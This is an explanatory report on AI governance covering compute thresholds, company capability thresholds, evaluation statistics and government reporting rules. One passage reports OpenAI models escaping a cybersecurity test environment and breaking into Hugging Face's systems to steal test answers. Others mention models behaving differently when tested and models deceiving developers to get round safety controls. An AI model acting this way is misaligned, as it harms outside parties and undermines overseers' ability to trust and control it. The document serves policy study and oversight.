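A training project includes more than the main training run. Suppose a company trains the model with 400 billion parameters, then improves it by *fine-tuning*, further training on selected examples, and by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The company also has the model write ten trillion tokens of *synthetic data*, keeps the best for training and discards the rest. Writing a token takes only the two prediction operations per parameter, so writing the data adds 0.8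 × 10^25 FLOP. The company also runs some experiments that fail, and discards the results.

| Part of the project | FLOP | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 3.6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Unpublished synthetic data, including discarded text | 0.8 × 10^25 | Counts | Not mentioned |
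| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Total | 7.6 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 4.8 to 7.6 × 10^25 |

The project is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the American threshold of 10^26, however California and New York count. At least one real model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, also falls between these thresholds. Austria's regulator put it at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

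If the company doubled every part of the project, whether it crossed the American threshold would depend on whether the synthetic data counted. The main run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would total 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and generating the synthetic data would raise the total to 1.12 × 10^26. California's definition includes "the original training run" and later modifications, but it doesn't make clear whether generating training data is part of the run. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words.

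The Commission's guidelines clarify the AI Act roughly as agreed statements clarified New START, although developers had no say in adopting them beyond a public consultation. For example, if a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to find those ten. The computation used to generate published synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other text on the internet. Failed experiments don't count either, even if researchers learned from them how to train the model better.

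Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds on another's model. Suppose company A releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, A is already responsible for a model above the threshold. B takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. B used less than that, so it has none of these duties.

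In California, the combined 1.1 × 10^26 operations would seem to make B's version a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to qualify the model, and neither company has done so on its own. Read literally, the law would leave the model with no frontier developer responsible for meeting its requirements. An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for modifications. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

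### A draft treaty that bans large runs

All three laws use compute to decide who has to take precautions. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, use it to decide what nobody may build. Their draft treaty has these limits:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing.
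- Above 10^24, training is banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, further training is banned above 10^23.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would prohibit training either model again, even though both used less computing power than the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities.

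The treaty is ultimately aimed at artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, quantities are only evidence of a holder's purpose.

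Chips can perform more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half of a 16-bit one. The EU counts every operation equally. The draft treaty counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to shorter numbers never lowers the total.

A limit on operations is of little use if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft requires states to keep every *covered chip cluster* in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster is covered if its chips together have more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if they exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Two servers with eight H100s each are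 exactly at the limit, so they are not covered. Adding a third such server in the same building makes all 24 chips a covered cluster, even if no cable connects them.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A lower number would slow training further but would also be harder to enforce. The researchers expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

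Negotiators would have to settle what counts as a single run. The EU adds up the computation a developer uses on a model over its whole life, whereas the draft sets its limits for each training run. A developer could therefore propose several further runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on an old model, each below the limit of 10^23. Inspectors could refuse to approve them, but a rule that added the runs together would leave less to argue about.

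### How closely compute tracks capability

Among models trained in similar ways at about the same time, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) nevertheless says the size of the main training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. Several developments weaken the link.

The first is better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, a developer could match a model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today with 10^26 FLOP eight months from now, which would not exceed California's threshold. After two years, it would need an eighth of the original amount.

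A fixed threshold that becomes too high to catch dangerous models can also become too low to single out the leading ones. The EU's category is for models that match the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as developers build larger models. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, as they have over the past decade, then after 20 months a model that was at the frontier when it passed 10^25 FLOP has a tenth of the frontier's compute but still exceeds the threshold.

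The total excludes computation at the time of use. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of visual puzzles, tried OpenAI's o3 model with two different amounts of computing power. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, though its training compute was the same both times. A model below the threshold may therefore gain abilities after its developer has finished training it, if a customer spends more on running it.

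*Distillation* makes training compute an even weaker proxy for a model's abilities. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities without the computing power needed to train the large one. In 2025, DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After training on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's larger model, R1, the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with extensive reinforcement learning, it solved 47%.

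Alibaba had trained the original on roughly 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the first formula. Even if DeepSeek's examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. Under the EU's guidelines, DeepSeek would become responsible for the resulting model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a third because it expected changes of that size to alter a model significantly, but this example suggests that much smaller changes can too.

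The EU also doesn't count the compute that went into training the large model. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law covered models that developers had distilled from frontier models, but the amendment removed that provision along with the cost condition.

Spreading a training run over several sites leaves the number of operations and the finished model much the same, but makes the run harder to detect. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example could be split among four data centres of 4,000 each. Scher and Thiergart expect a developer to use a few large data centres if large runs are legal, and to scatter the work if a treaty bans them. The visibility of large runs is therefore a better argument for compute thresholds in today's laws than in the treaty, where cheats would have most reason to hide. One remedy Scher and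 Thiergart find promising is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that a group can send text to users but can't exchange data fast enough to share in a training run.

### Revising the threshold and looking past it

California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The simplest response is to change the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, the National Law Review reports, but it can only recommend updates. A New York state office will make recommendations in annual reports from 2028. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission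 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

The draft treaty allows the fastest changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from both the United States and China. New START's commission had no such power over the warhead ceiling, but a compute limit, unlike a warhead limit, loses its meaning as engineers improve their methods.

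No compute threshold can separate two models that used the same compute but differ in ability. The EU allows exceptions in both directions for these cases. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model falls short of that standard, but has to meet its obligations while the Commission decides. The American definitions have no such exceptions, which makes them easier to apply but also easier to design around.

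The Commission can designate a model only if someone notices it. Developers must notify the Commission when they reach the threshold. If a capable model stays below it, the Commission may learn of the model only after its release, perhaps through an alert from the EU's panel of independent scientists.

The best argument for keeping compute thresholds is that they can trigger closer examination. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, which cost little compared with a training run of 10^25 operations. This favours a low threshold and makes the EU's figure easier to defend than California's. A ban needs a more accurate threshold. If 10^24 is too low, the draft treaty prevents useful models that would have been safe, and if better algorithms make it too high, the treaty permits the systems it was meant to stop. Scher and colleagues therefore also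 want to restrict research into better training methods, which would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

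## How an AI capability is defined by a test

A compute threshold can identify models for closer examination, but someone must then test what those models can do. AI companies run capability evaluations and compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. For the best-known thresholds, the company writes the wording, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so it can decide alone what an unclear phrase means. Two governments that relied on the same phrase would each have to test the model and reach the same answer.

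### From a threshold to a verdict

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Two competent institutes could test the same model against this wording and disagree without either making a mistake:

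| What they must fix | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The public one, which refuses many requests | One without refusals |
| Tasks | 200 written questions about viruses | Harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills |
| Tools | None | Web search and biological design software |
| Elicitation | One attempt at each question | Weeks of refining prompts, then the best of ten attempts |
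| Comparison group | Novices with today's internet | Novices with the tools of 2021 |
| Scoring | Another AI model grades each answer | Experts give credit only for finished work |
| Pass mark | Success rate at least doubles | Success rate rises by at least ten percentage points |

The version tested matters because a model that refuses to discuss viruses may still contain a great deal of information about them. Institute A learns what an ordinary user can get from the model, while Institute B learns what a thief could get by copying the weights and training the refusals away.

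The choice of comparison group alone can determine whether a model reaches the pass mark. For example, 30% of novices might finish a laboratory procedure with the model's help, 20% with today's internet, and 12% with only the tools of 2021. If the pass mark is a doubling of the success rate, the model falls short against today's internet (1.5 times) but reaches it against the tools of 2021 (2.5 times). If the pass mark is B's ten percentage points, the model reaches it against both.

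OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biology. A fixed baseline is sensible because one that moves with technology can hide a gradual rise. If ten successive models each raised novices' success by 10% over the last, no single model would double it, but together they would multiply it by 2.6. The practical drawback is that testers would need volunteers who have learned nothing from chatbots and a version of the web without AI-written answers.

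Elicitation, or how hard the testers try, is the hardest item to specify. Anthropic's early policy set it at 1% of the computing power used in training. For a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 250,000 hours on an H100, costing roughly $500,000 at $2 an hour. In October 2024 the company replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. The new standard is closer to the actual concern, since an attacker won't stop at 1%. But two governments could argue for years about how hard an adversary would try, whereas an auditor can check the 1% figure against a computing bill.

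Even a company that wants to elicit a model's full capabilities can fall short. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models.

### What three companies call dangerous

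OpenAI has two levels for each kind of ability. *High* means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and *Critical* means that it could open a new route. Anthropic gives its thresholds descriptive names. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels". The company derives these by identifying how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so.

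The table paraphrases OpenAI's wording of April 2025, Anthropic's of July 2026 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | High: helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
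| Biology, higher level | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person | Takes the place of scarce specialists in a well-funded team that develops new weapons | None |
| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
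| AI research | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI at similar cost |

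Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" for different levels of capability. Google DeepMind's critical level for biology concerns actors with modest resources, which puts it closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. If a treaty required developers to report every "critical" model, Google DeepMind would have to report models that OpenAI could leave out. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas, so its framework now also has two kinds of threshold, but they don't correspond neatly to OpenAI's two.

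The lower biological thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic are similar, but OpenAI's covers creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also includes using it. A model that could teach a novice to grow a pathogen but not to spread it might therefore cross only OpenAI's threshold. The higher thresholds differ in who gets the help. OpenAI's applies to help for an expert, while Anthropic's applies to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and depends on whether the model can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

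The companies disagree about how much acceleration of AI research is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress itself, not of researchers' productivity. If larger computers and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months or a superhuman research agent.

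Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026. The second revision, in July, addressed a case the first had missed, where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the threshold is meant to detect acceleration. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to turn into something it can measure. In February, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier AI-research threshold, but said that this took more subjective judgment than it would have liked.

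A verdict on a model's capability can depend on a single vague word. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser's protections and gain full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but one of the two definitions of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and the framework doesn't say how many that is. OpenAI could resolve the doubt in favour of caution, but a government accused of breaking a treaty would have a strong incentive to argue that two systems are not "many".

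Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so it has no counterpart to the most serious label OpenAI has given any of its models. OpenAI's labels may soon change again, because the company said in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, states that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

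### How the set-up moves the score

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can do this in essentially all of the environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

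The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% with the adapted set-up and 62.7% with the standard one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the gap. The adapted set-up let the model keep its reasoning between moves, while the standard set-up removed it after every move so that models from different companies faced the same conditions.

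The tester's choice of set-up determines whether the new model looks better than the old one. The newer model gained 7.6 points on the standard version, but the two are indistinguishable on the adapted version because the older model had already reached the top of the scale.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers objected because the adapted set-up was not available to OpenAI's rivals. This objection is fair when a test compares companies, but it matters less when the test is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker would use whichever set-up worked best. A regime with both purposes would need scores with and without the adaptation.

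Differences between tests can matter as much as differences in set-up. Several groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through their findings:

- OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra.
- Sequitur Research found large improvements.
- SecureBio found that the model had become better at some tasks and worse at others.
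- Two outside experts thought its ideas for biological threats were weak overall.

In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model among the most capable, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement. OpenAI kept the model at High for biology and Critical for cyberattacks. The testers set different tasks, so their results could all be correct. But a state that wanted a particular result could have chosen the tester that reported it.

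### What governments learned by testing together

Government AI institutes from several countries have tried to reduce such differences by running tests jointly. Their network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They looked at its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made things up when it was supposed to rely on a given text. Although their governments were friendly and wanted to agree, the institutes had to debug their code together before they could interpret the results. Their first finding, according to Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), was that small differences in method can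 have a large effect on the outcome.

The second exercise, in February 2025, was meant to produce a better shared method for testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Participants gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. People and AI models both graded the answers, so that participants could compare their grades.

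By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. One group of institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. Another tested their hacking skills. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

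UK AISI reports that the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. The better of two models reached about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% for the best results in the earlier exercise on conversations. UK AISI treats this comparison only as a hint that agents are less safe than chatbots, because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

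Grading was another source of disagreement. If an agent emails a customer's address to a colleague, whether it has leaked data depends on who the colleague is and what the company allows. Two people can judge the same case differently, and an automated grader's result can differ from a person's. In June 2026 Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data in routine work, with no attacker involved. The test focused on one type of failure that had been hard to judge in the larger exercise.

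None of the three network exercises assessed whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. That would be harder because the tasks would be secret, the strongest models belong to companies, and a government might dislike the result.

### How much a score varies by chance

Two institutes that agree on everything in the first table can still get different scores if each draws its own tasks. OpenAI's newest internal test of Astra's hacking skills contains 20 software flaws, and a hypothetical model that exploits 14 of them scores 70%. If testers had picked 20 other flaws of the same general kind, the score would have been somewhat different. The usual estimate of this *sampling error* for a success rate p on n tasks is:

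standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 70% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 50% to 90%. The testers would need about 320 tasks to narrow it to five points either way.

The difference between two institutes' scores varies even more than either score alone, because both contain error. With 20 tasks each, the institutes could report scores of 55% and 80% even if the ability they measured were the same. The parties to a treaty would need to agree on a tolerance for such gaps, much wider than the 3% that New START's inspectors allowed on a missile's length.

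Sampling error can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. If the threshold is 12 tasks out of 20, a model that can do 70% of such tasks has an 11% chance of falling short, and one that can do only half of them has a 25% chance of reaching it. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make it more likely that a dangerous model goes undetected.

A model can score zero on a test and still have some of the ability being tested. A model that can solve one task in eight has about a 7% chance of failing all 20 tasks in a test. Results also depend on how many attempts are allowed. If each attempt at a target has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who allows one attempt would therefore report a much lower ability for the same model than a tester who allows 20.

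Adding tasks to a test reduces random error but not bias from a poor set-up. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and adding tasks of the same kind won't correct for that.

### Whether a score predicts harm

A test is *valid* if it measures what its users want to know. A model may answer every written question about virology correctly without enabling a novice to grow a virus, because the novice also needs materials, equipment, manual skill and some idea of what to do when a culture dies.

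For that reason, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes plans for laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. In a large study of this type, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

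About 5% of participants with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with just under 7% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI models already did well on written biology tests at the time, but they did not give participants a large advantage in the lab.

The result has limits that matter for a threshold. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Applying the formula for sampling error to both groups shows that the AI's true effect could have been anything from a clear reduction in the success rate to nearly a doubling. The participants with AI also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore showed that mid-2025 models did not make novices succeed reliably, but they could not rule out help that would count as significant under some definitions.

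The larger problem is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones were available by the time the results appeared. Testers can repeat a written test on a new model in an afternoon, but a laboratory trial takes months. They could run an occasional trial to measure how well written tests predict real performance, and rely on written tests in between. This resembles calibrating seismic stations with an explosion of known size, except that the relationship between test scores and real performance may change with every generation of models and users.

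A trial can also miss harm that does occur. Volunteers work fixed hours, while someone determined to build a weapon may spend a year on it, recruit friends and fail many times. But the volunteers had a working laboratory, which many would-be attackers would struggle to get. No experiment can ethically include an actual attack, so testers will always have to use judgment to infer the risk of one from even the highest score.

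### Fixed tests or changing ones

A fixed, shared test is attractive for a treaty because both sides can inspect it before they sign, repeat each other's results, and compare this year's models with last year's. A developer also knows in advance what it will have to show. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

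A known test soon stops measuring the ability it was designed to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws. OpenAI worried about *contamination*, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new set of 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on this set. A developer could also deliberately train a model to do well or badly on a published test. In biology, publishing the questions might help someone build a weapon.

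In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now asks for a general argument about a model's risks. That is reasonable for a company that wants to respond quickly to its own findings, but it would work badly in a treaty. Each side would have to accept the other's idea of a good argument, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what a good argument is.

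A regime could instead keep the test procedure fixed and change the tasks. The parties would agree on the number of tasks, the tools, the computing budget and the grading, then draw new tasks for each round. Each side could contribute half the tasks, so that neither could choose them all to suit its own model, and both could commit to their tasks with a cryptographic digest before seeing which model they would test. This would work best for hacking, because newly disclosed flaws provide a steady supply of tasks and a program can check whether an attack succeeded. Laboratory tasks are slower to design and much more expensive to run.

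New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so testers would have to run an older model on both sets. If it scored 50% on last year's questions and 40% on this year's, the new set is probably harder, and a new model that scores 50% on it has improved. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests after releasing the model and published the model's results on the new versions (OpenAI (2026)). A treaty using this method would have to require developers to keep their old models working, with the original set-up, long after customers had stopped using them.

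## What AI developers report to governments

The European Union, California and China require AI developers to report on their models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. American and British government institutes also test new models, but only when companies agree. Together these governments collect much of what an arms-control regime would: advance notices, declarations, updates and incident reports. They differ most in how far they can check what they receive.

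### What each government asks for

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold for systemic risk. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

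The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, so this summary can cover risks that the published reports don't. But the office has no power to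 test models, so it must largely trust the summary.

New York's law copies most of California's but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that developers must also file disclosures with the state. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

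China regulates services offered to the public more than the models behind them. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A company that uses a model only for its own research doesn't have to file it. A national standard sets out how providers should test their services. For example, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. These pass marks are clearer than any in the EU or American rules, but they mostly concern political content, discrimination and privacy, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

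The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, as Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArcaMax. But the US government can also compel developers to act. That same month, it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

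| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | China | US and UK institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | As in California | Public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Company agrees |
| Content | Notice, safety framework, model report, incidents | Framework, model report, internal-use risks, incidents | Similar to California, plus company disclosures | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Access to the model and technical information |
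| Deadline | Notice in two weeks; model report by release; first incident report in 2 to 15 days | Model report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents in 72 hours | Assessment before launch; algorithm filing within ten working days after it | By agreement, often before release |
| Updates | At least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | New report for a substantially changed model; yearly framework review | Similar to California | Within ten working days of a change to the filing | By agreement |
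| Confidentiality | AI Office sees the full report; the public may get a summary | Public-records law doesn't reach incident reports or internal-use summaries | Developers may redact published documents | Public register gives only basic details | Institutes publish some results |
| Power to check | Can demand documents, test models and order withdrawal | Attorney general can seek penalties; no power to test | Can make and enforce rules | Can inspect and demand details of data and algorithms | Only what the company allows |

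### One model under the EU rules

Suppose an American company that has signed the code plans its first model above the EU threshold. On 1 February 2027 it books enough chips for 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It has until 15 February to notify the Commission and explain its compute estimate. The AI Office therefore learns of the model months before anyone can test it.

The code then gives the company four weeks, until 15 March, to adopt a safety framework that states which risks it will test for and what level of risk it will accept. The company must give the AI Office a full copy within five working days.

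The company releases the model on 1 September and submits its model report by that day. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and any findings by outside evaluators. In it, the company also has to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable. If the company can't finish the report in time, it can send an interim version and take another 15 working days, until 22 September.

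In November the company wants to let customers connect the model to laboratory robots. For the September report it tested only how well the model answered questions, so the report's argument about biological risk may no longer hold. The company must revise the report before it offers the feature. Less important changes can wait for the regular update, which the code requires at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

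On 10 January 2028 the company discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. It has five days to send a first report, and must then report on its progress at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 March, its final report is due by 30 April. The deadline for the first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

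### Incidents that the developer doesn't notice

All these incident deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test found a previously unknown flaw in their test environment and used it to reach the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

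California's definition would probably not have covered this incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could have disputed. The EU's code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

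New York's reporting system will also be open to the public, so a victim can report an incident without waiting for the developer to notice it. This gives the state a second source for checking the developer's report. According to IRMI, the form covers the date, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An investigator would need much more information to work out why a model behaved as it did. On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an outline of the questions investigators should answer and the access they might need.

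### What makes an evaluation record usable

If a developer reports only that its model scored 62% on a virology test and that experts do better, a regulator can't tell how many questions there were, whether the model could search the web, or who the experts were. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 72%, which would include an expert score of 70%.

*STREAM*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists what a reader needs to judge such a result. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The fields fall into six groups:

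- the threat that the test relates to, and what score would be worrying;
- how the testers built the test and graded the answers;
- which version of the model they tested, with what tools, prompts and computing budget;
- the scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty;
- how people performed on the same tasks, and how the testers chose them;
- how the result affected the developer's conclusion about risk.

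Most of these fields record choices that two honest institutes could make differently, such as the tools or the comparison group. Reporting them lets a reader see why the institutes' scores aren't comparable. The field on worrying scores also makes it harder for a developer to explain away a high result, if the developer set the worrying level before running the test.

A summary can still hide mistakes in grading. The EU's code therefore calls for developers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Five samples would often miss a rare problem. If graders misjudged one answer in ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples would contain a mistake.

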